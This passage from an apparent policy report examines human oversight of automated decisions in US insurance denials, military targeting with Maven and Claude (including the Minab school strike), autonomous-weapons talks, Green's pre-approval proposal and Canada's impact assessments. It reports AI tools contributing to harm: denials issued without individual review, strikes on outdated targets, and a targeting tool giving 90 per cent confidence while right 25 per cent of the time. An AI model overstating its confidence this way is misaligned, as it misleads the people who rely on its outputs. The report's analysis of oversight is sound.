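| Utah, from January 2027 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgment and does not rely solely on any other source | Probably not, but this is hard to prove |
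| Washington, since June 2026 | A licensed professional reviews the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's circumstances | No |

"Sole basis" is weak wording because an insurer needs only one other basis. In Iowa, an insurer could argue that the doctor relied on the coverage policy as well as the software, even if the software had applied that policy. Iowa's separate requirement that a qualified person make the denial helps, but the insurer can cite that person's signature as evidence of compliance. Indiana's rule is more specific about the medical record, but any employee or contractor can be the one who reads it.

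Georgia requires the participation of a clinical peer, usually a clinician in a similar field to the one who requested the care. This helps when a cancer specialist would otherwise face a reviewer who has never treated cancer. But the word "participates" does not specify how much the peer must do. The rule that AI must not supersede the peer's judgment protects a peer who disagrees with the software, but does little when the peer has not formed a view.

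Utah's requirement of "independent medical judgment" rules out what this doctor did, but it is hard to enforce because judgment can't be observed directly. The insurer could produce 300 statements that the doctor had exercised it. A Pennsylvania bill would have required reviewers to document their assessments, giving regulators something to check, but it had stalled by May 2026. Washington's wording is easier to enforce, even without a minimum review time, because it lists what the reviewer must look at. A log showing that the doctor never opened the records would be strong evidence of a breach.

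Oklahoma's bill would have required a doctor to review each recommendation but not to exercise independent judgment, so the doctor could have read it and accepted it. National Law Review listed the bill as pending on 2 July 2026, but it has almost certainly lapsed, because Oklahoma's legislature must end its regular session in May and cannot carry bills over to the new legislature elected in November.

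The laws also differ in which software and decisions they cover. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Software that only matches codes against a list is an algorithm in the usual sense, but it might well fall outside a rule about AI. Indiana's law avoids this problem by covering any automated process, and Utah's by covering recommendations from any source. Washington's strict rule applies to prior authorisation, so it would not help someone whose insurer refuses to pay a bill after treatment.

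Strict wording can make doctors spend more time on a denial than it needs. If a clinic bills for a blood test with an unrelated diagnosis code, 12 seconds may be enough to see the mismatch. At five minutes each, 300 such denials would take a doctor 25 hours. An insurer could reduce this work by asking the clinic to correct the code before a doctor reviews the claim, which would also help patients whose only problem is a typing error.

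### Patients whom the state laws do not protect

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law, generally exempts private employers' self-insured plans from state insurance laws. In these plans, the employer pays employees' medical bills itself and may hire an insurer to handle the paperwork. KFF notes that most workers with insurance through an employer are in such plans. Two people in Washington state could therefore have the same insurer's name on their cards and be refused the same scan, yet only the one whose employer buys insurance might benefit from the state's law.

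ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the federal government has not explained what this means when an insurer uses AI. The US Department of Labor sued one large plan administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without judging each patient's medical need. The case ended in a settlement that included a fund for people whose claims the company had wrongly denied.

*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes a way around ERISA proposed by the law professor Jennifer Oliva. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, but generally not product safety laws that apply to everyone. Oliva argues that a state could therefore regulate coverage software as a product. A specialised state office would test the software before sale and monitor it afterwards, much as federal regulators do with high-risk medical devices. Vendors would have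 to disclose enough information for patients to appeal, and patients could sue. Oliva would consider it a success if testing made clinically unsound algorithms unprofitable to sell.

Oliva concedes that courts might still apply ERISA, but argues that the rules would still reach other kinds of coverage, including Medicare Advantage. This may be optimistic, since federal Medicare law barred most of the state claims against UnitedHealth. Another difficulty is that the duties would fall on vendors, but insurers told the commissioners that they had developed 55 per cent of their models internally with outside components and 10 per cent entirely internally. To cover those models, a state would have to treat the insurers as vendors, which comes closer to regulating the plan itself.

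State laws also leave many patients uninformed. Georgia does not explicitly require insurers to disclose their use of AI to members. Iowa requires an attestation of the reviewer's qualifications, but the insurer sends it to the requesting doctor, not the patient. Utah requires insurers to describe on their websites how they use AI, but these descriptions do not show whether software influenced a particular denial. Indiana does better by requiring disclosure whenever an insurer uses AI to refuse prior authorisation or downcode a claim.

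The Cigna case shows how hard it can be for patients to know whether PxDx was used on their claims. Three of the six plaintiffs complained about PxDx, but Cigna presented evidence that it had not used PxDx on their claims, and they had no evidence that it had. The court therefore dismissed their legal claims about the process. Cigna says that it sends a separate letter with the reasons whenever it denies a claim through PxDx.

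### Federal pressure and Medicare's own pilot

A December 2025 executive order by President Trump created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. His administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state rules while leaving states free to enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm. It is unclear whether this proposal would override state laws on insurance denials. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override these laws, but that the threat of a federal lawsuit still puts pressure on states.

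Federal rules already cover part of the problem. Medicare Advantage insurers may not judge medical necessity with software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review denials based on medical necessity. These rules took effect before the June 2024 denials that the inspector general studied, so they evidently did not prevent poor initial decisions.

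The government is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, which pays for care directly and has rarely required prior authorisation. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction Model (WISeR), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*. Under the model, technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services. Supporters hope it will cut waste and clinically unsupported care, while critics expect more denials of necessary care.

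WISeR's effect on patients is still unknown. KFF's May 2026 account gives no denial or appeal figures and notes that attempts to obtain information about the pilot's AI tools have led to litigation. Even a clear rise in denials would be hard to attribute to AI, because the pilot introduces AI and prior authorisation together. To separate their effects, the government would need to have people review some requests without AI.

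### The insurers' case

Fast decisions benefit patients as well as insurers. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2024. If software can approve a request in minutes, a patient may leave hospital for a nursing facility that afternoon instead of waiting over a weekend. A law that required a doctor to read every file would delay care for many patients whose requests would be approved anyway. The state laws mostly avoid this by applying their strictest rules to denials.

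Insurers can also argue that software applies a coverage policy more consistently than hundreds of reviewers would, which is an advantage if the policy is sound and the records are complete. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes, and a patient who lives alone can need different care from others with the same diagnosis. Hospitals also use AI to prepare bills, sometimes with codes that bring higher payments, so insurers have a legitimate reason to check those bills quickly.

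Industry representatives add that insurers remain legally responsible for every claim, whether or not they use AI. This answers the worry that nobody would be responsible, but it deters wrong denials only if patients enforce it. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023. If an insurer facing similar prices wrongly denied 100 stays, and patients appealed and won at the rates the inspector general found, it would pay for 17 stays and avoid paying about $1.3 million for the other 83. It might have to pay for some home care instead, but without a lawsuit or fine, legal responsibility gives it little financial reason to improve its first decisions.

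Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorisation denials that involve clinical issues. The pledge accepts the principle behind the state laws, but it could leave the doctor who gives 300 signatures an hour in much the same position as Oklahoma's bill would have.

### Data that would show whether the laws work

Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of their prior authorisation denials that AI aided. This figure could stay the same even if patients' chances of being denied changed a great deal. For example, if an insurer cut its denials from 100 to 50 per 1,000 requests, and AI aided 60 per cent of them both times, the reported figure would still be 60 per cent.

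The inspector general recommends that the agency running Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor involved. States could collect the same data from the insurers they regulate. To evaluate the new laws, they would also need to know whether software recommended a denial, what records the reviewer opened and for how long, and the result of any appeal.

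ERISA's exemption provides a comparison group. Suppose that after January 2027 a Utah insurer's denial rate falls from 12 to 9 per cent in plans the new law covers, and from 11 to 10 per cent in the exempt self-insured plans it administers. The fall in the exempt plans suggests that denials would have dropped by about one percentage point anyway, so the law's effect is probably nearer two points than three. If the insurer changed its procedures for both groups in response to the law, this comparison would underestimate the effect.

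A lower denial rate could also mean that insurers were approving useless treatment, or that doctors had stopped requesting care they expected insurers to refuse. Independent doctors should therefore recheck a random sample of decisions, including denials that nobody appealed. Georgia and Utah would also need samples from 2026, before their new rules begin in January 2027, so insurers there should keep those records.

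## Military targeting and the limits of human approval

Unlike a wrongful denial of care, an air strike cannot be undone on appeal, so a useful check has to come before anyone fires. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that are exclusively military. The main US safeguard is that people, not software, decide what to strike. The US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put heavy pressure on that safeguard because American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

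### From sensor data to a commander's approval

The military calls the sequence from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". For a fixed site such as a naval base, it runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence analysts study satellite images and other data, and record in a database what the site is. The main American database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.
2. Staff draw up a list of proposed targets that would serve the operation's aims.
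3. Imagery and targeting specialists check the proposals, and lawyers advise on them. An optional step called target vetting tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.
4. A commander decides whether to strike.
5. A crew launches the weapon.

Palantir's Maven Smart System now operates between the first intelligence and the later reviews, combining more than 150 kinds of data for commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times reports that Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons, and uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Preparing a list of targets used to take hours, but before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

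Some of the time saved had been spent on drudgery. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, which adds nothing to anyone's judgment. But in the hours staff spent assembling a list, one of them might also have looked at a site and had doubts. The draft justification is also a risk if lawyers read it before forming their own view, because in the experiments with simulated criminal cases, wrong advice did the most damage when it came first.

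### What the Pentagon's directive covers

Maven recommends targets to people, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target by itself once someone has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. In Baum and Laux's terms, a commander who approves Maven's recommendations is a gate, while the operator of an autonomous weapon is at best a switch. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a pilot makes every decision.

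Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes the Pentagon's best-known rule on the subject, a 2023 directive. It requires that "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems" be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This requirement applies to the design of weapons, and Maven is not a weapon, so a commander could approve each of its recommendations after ten seconds without any weapon's design breaching the rule. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 use almost the same phrase about AI in general, including software like Maven, but neither document specifies what "appropriate" means.

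The Pentagon nevertheless relies on the directive. When CNN asked about the Pentagon's legal guidance on AI in war, an official cited the directive and said that a human operator had always been in the loop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". His statement can be true even if the person deciding has no way to notice a mistake.

The law of armed conflict applies regardless of the technology used. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. But Lyngaas reports that the law puts no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a military may use AI.

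### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had its own website.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

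In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to choose targets. Staff entered the school site into Maven while it was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became a recommended target for the first day. On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, puts the total at 168 or more.

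Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", because people maintained the data that Maven used, which was outdated. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, thought the same but had no inside knowledge. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Older failures support this reading. In the mid-2010s, some American target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

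Critics of the military's use of AI emphasize speed more. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir added such checks only after the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

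The two readings are compatible. The outdated record explains how the school got onto the list, and the rush may explain why nobody took it off. But more time alone would not have been enough. The record had been wrong for years before the rush, and a reviewer who studied it for an hour would still have read that the building was a naval facility. The commander had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power but probably lacked epistemic access. To catch the error, somebody had to look beyond the target database, for instance at the school's website. Even the old imagery might have been enough, because The New York Times reported that it was seven years old, so it was probably taken after the football pitch appeared.

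The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams were the staff most likely to look further into a target. Their work included mapping the civilians around it and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike it. According to people with direct knowledge, Hegseth had cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. It is unclear whether their review would have raised questions about the site.

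Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the programme that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017, so the shortage of skilled reviewers began before the cuts and the war.

Much of the evidence is still secret. The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but it remained unpublished. It is therefore unclear whether anyone did the optional vetting, or why staff thought Maven would catch outdated records. Published accounts also do not show how long anyone looked at the school's entry.

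In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding but could support cases in international courts.

Meanwhile the Pentagon kept expanding its use of Maven. In March it made the system a "program of record", which is meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule required the Pentagon to first pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly for what had happened.

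### How much checking a thousand targets need

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Checking each for 30 minutes would take 500 hours, a day's work for 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If two people had to check each target separately, as the AI Act requires for some facial recognition matches, it would take 125 people.

| Reviewers, each working 12 hours | Time available for each of 1,000 targets |
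|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds |
| 10 | About 7 minutes |
| 42 | About 30 minutes |

The first row represents Central Command's civilian-harm team after the cuts, and the second represents the team before them. Even before the cuts, the team would have had little time for each target if it had received the whole list on the day.

Several people can check different targets at once, and they can check buildings before a war begins, so these figures do not show that anyone approved the school in 86 seconds. Ten reviewers working ten hours a day could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 fixed sites in five days. The time available to review targets for the opening attack therefore depended mostly on when the administration gave its order and how many reviewers the military had kept.

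Careful human review of targets is harder to sustain during a war. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Central Command before the war, said that its system could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. Some targets move, and a missile launcher that survives for another half hour may kill people. A commander could fairly object that people also die when reviewers wrongly delay valid strikes.

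Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to strike a civilian site compared with delaying a valid strike. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites and that reviewers catch two of them. If striking a civilian site is 100 times as bad, review does more good than harm as long as it delays fewer than 200 valid strikes. If it is ten times as bad, the limit is 20.

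Mistakes can also build up along the kill chain. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the AI tools at each step are unreliable and feed into one another. If five successive steps were each right 95 per cent of the time, and none corrected an earlier mistake, all five would be right for only 77 per cent of targets.

Older accuracy figures for the military's tools are much lower than 95 per cent. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In 2021, an experimental Air Force tool was right about 25 per cent of the time but gave a confidence rating of 90 per cent, so a reviewer could not have used that rating to decide what to check. Newer models may do far better. These figures are also for recognising objects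 in images, whereas the error at Minab was in a written record.

### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

Minab is one strike, and a larger sample might show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, attempted such a study with The Intercept in November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares strikes in Somalia attributed to American forces in the two years before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven's image recognition there, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the results, from which the last row is derived.

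| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra civilian deaths, because 153 strikes at the earlier rate would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets faster.

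But the rules changed at almost the same time. In 2017 the Trump administration loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, as Oladipo (2026) recounts in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is also small enough to be chance, because it represents roughly 9 strikes in the first period and 31 in the second.

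The study has no comparison group, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Counts of civilian deaths are also disputed. According to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, US Africa Command acknowledges that its operations in Somalia have killed six civilians, while Airwars estimates up to 170.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and concludes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to advocates who promise precision, but the figures could look much the same if Maven had slightly reduced the harm per strike while looser rules increased it. Palantir responded to the study that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The published article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

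One case in the article shows how software can contribute to a death even when it detects an object correctly and a person makes the decision to attack. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that might not have happened without the detection. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the commander misjudged the threat from a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

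A better study would compare strikes made with and without AI in the same place and under the same rules. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the United States may not be recording its use of AI in individual strikes. If so, researchers could not make that comparison even if it published every file. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

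### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

A supplier can try to impose limits that the law does not. According to Airwars, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards that prevent Claude from being used for surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth called the company's chief executive an "ideological lunatic", and the dispute led to a legal battle.

Contract terms can take effect before a legislature agrees on rules, and the company that builds a model may know better than its customer where the model fails. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so the Pentagon can look for a supplier with fewer conditions, and civilians near a target cannot enforce the terms. The Pentagon can also object that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the country fights.

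Anthropic's limit on weapons, like the Pentagon's directive, distinguishes systems that attack by themselves from systems that advise. The Decoder reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. It is not publicly known whether Claude suggested the school, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented it from doing so, because a commander still had to approve the strike.

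### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) and other groups asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

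The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference. If all of them were parties, they would have had enough votes under a two-thirds rule, which would require 86. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing The Guardian, notes that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

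*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the final night. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. This became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by about 2 a.m. one "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly still objected. By 3:30 a.m. the drafters had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

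The United States and Russia argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* describes a working paper in which the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments can adopt non-binding rules, and update them as technology changes, faster than they can a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

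A weapon that aborts an attack when it detects a child would support that last point. But outsiders can rarely test the general claim, because governments often do not disclose how involved humans were in an attack. The argument about speed is weaker, because more than ten years of talks have not produced a non-binding instrument either.

According to TechCentral.ie's *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons*, Russian official Oleg Postnikov argued that countries must first agree on definitions, and that "artificial intelligence" has no agreed meaning. But a treaty could define autonomous weapons by what they do, whether or not they contain AI.

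Existing law gave the UN mission a standard for judging the Minab strike. The law is weaker before a strike, because it requires commanders to take "feasible" precautions, and the command that sets the pace also determines how much checking is feasible. A rule requiring human control might narrow that discretion. Antena 3's *Rusia și SUA au eliminat cerința controlului uman asupra inteligenței artificiale militare*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia had such a requirement removed from the draft at expert talks in September. Both countries reportedly hold that a person need not verify an algorithm's choice of target before a strike. That position is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions.

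Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, for example through the UN General Assembly, where in October 163 states backed a call for negotiations. Without the consensus rule, a majority could adopt a text quickly, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. It might still influence them if their allies refused to buy or host banned weapons.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to the strike on Minab. The UN's working definition covers only systems that both select and attack a target, and Maven leaves the attack to people. To regulate systems like Maven, governments would need rules on how staff verify a recommended target and how old the records on that target may be.

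## Proposals to decide in advance whether a system may be used

Rules for verifying a target or a benefit claim apply only once an organisation is using a system. The earlier decision to buy the system can matter more, because it largely determines what reviewers will see and how much time they will get. Green would make that decision the main point of control. He bases his argument on a survey of 41 policies, from many countries, that call for human oversight of government algorithms.

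Twenty of the policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, which, like the GDPR's Article 22, leaves room for token human reviewers. Another 14 stress that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" involvement. These seven suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information, but none defines how much of this is enough.

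Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The experiments and field studies described earlier largely support this, although Allegheny County's call screeners and the best tenth of bail judges are exceptions. Second, a reviewer's presence makes a bad system easier to defend. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detectives had made a mistake, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

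Green's other main example is a 2016 Wisconsin case in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence of a man named Loomis partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and that if it may change some, the court's doubts about its accuracy still stand. He infers a lot from a finding about one man's sentence, but his point about accuracy is hard to answer.

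### Testing a fraud score before anyone uses it

Under Green's alternative, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must publish a written justification, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. It may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has reviewed and approved the justification.

Suppose a city's benefits office wants software that scores claims for the risk of fraud. The office first has to check that the use does not cross a "red line", meaning a use so unjust that no amount of accuracy would make it acceptable. It then considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. Green combines the two:

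| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

The office could test whether the score is reliable by fully investigating 1,000 randomly chosen claims. Its old fraud cases would not be enough, because they come only from claims that somebody already suspected. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims contain serious overpayments, and the score flags 100 claims, including 30 of those 50. Officials who checked the flagged claims would find serious overpayments in 30 per cent of them, six times the 5 per cent they would find by picking claims at random. The score would therefore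 help them choose which files to read. But if the office stopped payments on all 100 flagged claims, 70 of the families affected would not have been seriously overpaid.

So the office can justify one use of the score and not the other. It might still argue that an official will read each flagged file before stopping a payment. Green would ask for evidence that this review works, first from quick experiments with members of the public and then from a trial with the office's own staff. For example, officials could read the files of 700 innocent claimants flagged by the score. If officials who cannot see the score wrongly stop 40 payments, and officials who can see it wrongly stop 100, the planned oversight has failed. The office could then let the software choose the files but hide the score from the person who decides.

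| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | Legislators | The purpose of the system | The law bans this use |
| Fitness for the task | The office, in a published report | Full investigation of a random sample | The score does little better than chance, or much worse for one group |
| Human oversight | The office, in the same report | A trial with its own officials | Officials decide no better with the score than without it |
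| Public approval | The city council | The report, and comments from the public | The council votes against it |
| Monitoring | The office, reporting to the council | Overrides and repeated random checks | Results fall below those the council approved |

Green's local model for the public stage is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at an open meeting and get the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the American "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. This is a weaker check because the agency makes the final decision, though a court may later strike the rule down if the agency ignored the comments.

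An obvious objection is that a review delays the use of the system. If the office can check 100 claims a month, the score would help it find about 25 more overpayments each month, so it would miss about 225 during a nine-month review. The office can usually reclaim an overpayment later, but a family evicted after a wrong decision may not get its home back. That is a reason to wait in this case, but the case for waiting would be weaker for a tool that identifies children in danger.

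A long review is also less suited to software that changes often. The supplier of a language model may replace it several times a year, so the council could approve a version that no longer exists. The office would then need to keep its test files and run each new version on them. It would return to the council only if the results got worse.

Green's default is also questionable because, where the evidence is mixed, he keeps human decisions, which nobody has to justify in the same way. If officials now pick files by rumour or surname, choosing to keep that process also harms people. Green accepts that rejecting an algorithm does not mean doing nothing, but a fair report would have to include an equally strict test of the present process.

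Pressure from residents ended Flint's use of its pipe-finding tool, which suggests that a public vote can also lead to a bad decision. A council may instead trust the vendor, who knows the product best and supplies most of the evidence. Green wants the source code and training data to be open to inspection, but many vendors will resist this. An office can test a system on its own random sample without seeing the code or training data, so such a test is probably the better protection against the vendor's influence over the council.

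### Canada's graded assessment

Canada has required something like the first stage since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into production. The directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision. Users of the process include the national police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*).

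The assessment is a questionnaire. The version described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as the requirement at Levels III and IV that a human make the final decision.

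Grading avoids applying the same requirements to a parking permit as to a deportation, but the scoring has some odd effects. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which is Level III. If the department's answers on risk reduction earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the tool cuts the risk score by 15 per cent, to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent. The system then drops to Level II, where the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 risk-reduction points, so a department that has consulted nobody can still get the reduction.

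The tool also has departments choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they cannot answer. Suppose the vendor will not explain how it prepared its data, and accurate answers would have added 8 points. The same system would score 82 points, or 49 per cent, and again fall to Level II. A department can therefore face lighter duties because it knows less about what it is buying. Giving unknown answers the highest score would reverse this effect and give the vendor a reason to supply the information.

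Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, once at the design stage and again before launch, and nobody outside government has to approve the result. The original directive required approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, only for Level IV systems. Canada requires the written justification and publication that Green proposes, but not the public vote or the test of whether reviewers can do their job.

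It is unclear how well Canadian departments comply with the duty to assess their systems. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation, reports only 18 assessments by 2024, which could mean that departments ignored the duty or that few of their systems fell under it. The law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, "and some are".

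The Government of Canada's own *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* noted that departments did not have to publish the expert reviews of their systems, and that the directive was unclear about when to release an assessment. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, a fourth review has since led to more detailed questions and greater responsibility for senior officials.

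### What public registers reveal

Without a list of the systems in use, nobody can tell whether an assessment is missing. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one. Canada followed in November 2025 with a federal register that covers 42 institutions and more than 400 systems, from early experiments to tools in daily use (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

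Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They found that 86 per cent of the systems serve internal purposes, mainly efficiency, which partly explains why there are so many more systems than assessments. Entries give details such as a system's purpose, developer, users and data sources, but contain much less information about staff training, the judgment staff exercise or how they deal with uncertain results. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability" and may turn accountability into an exercise in filling out forms.

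That criticism is fair, but it sets a high standard for a register. Journalists and campaign groups can use one to find systems worth questioning, but individuals cannot use it to find out whether a system has assessed them. Dutch residents could have learned from published legislation that SyRI existed, but they would have needed an individual notice to learn whether it had assessed them.

A register can also stay nearly empty. The British government launched a standard for recording public algorithms in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records almost a year after that change. Departments faced no obvious consequence for leaving systems out. A finance ministry could change this by refusing to pay for any system without an entry.

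### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) goes further than a register. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

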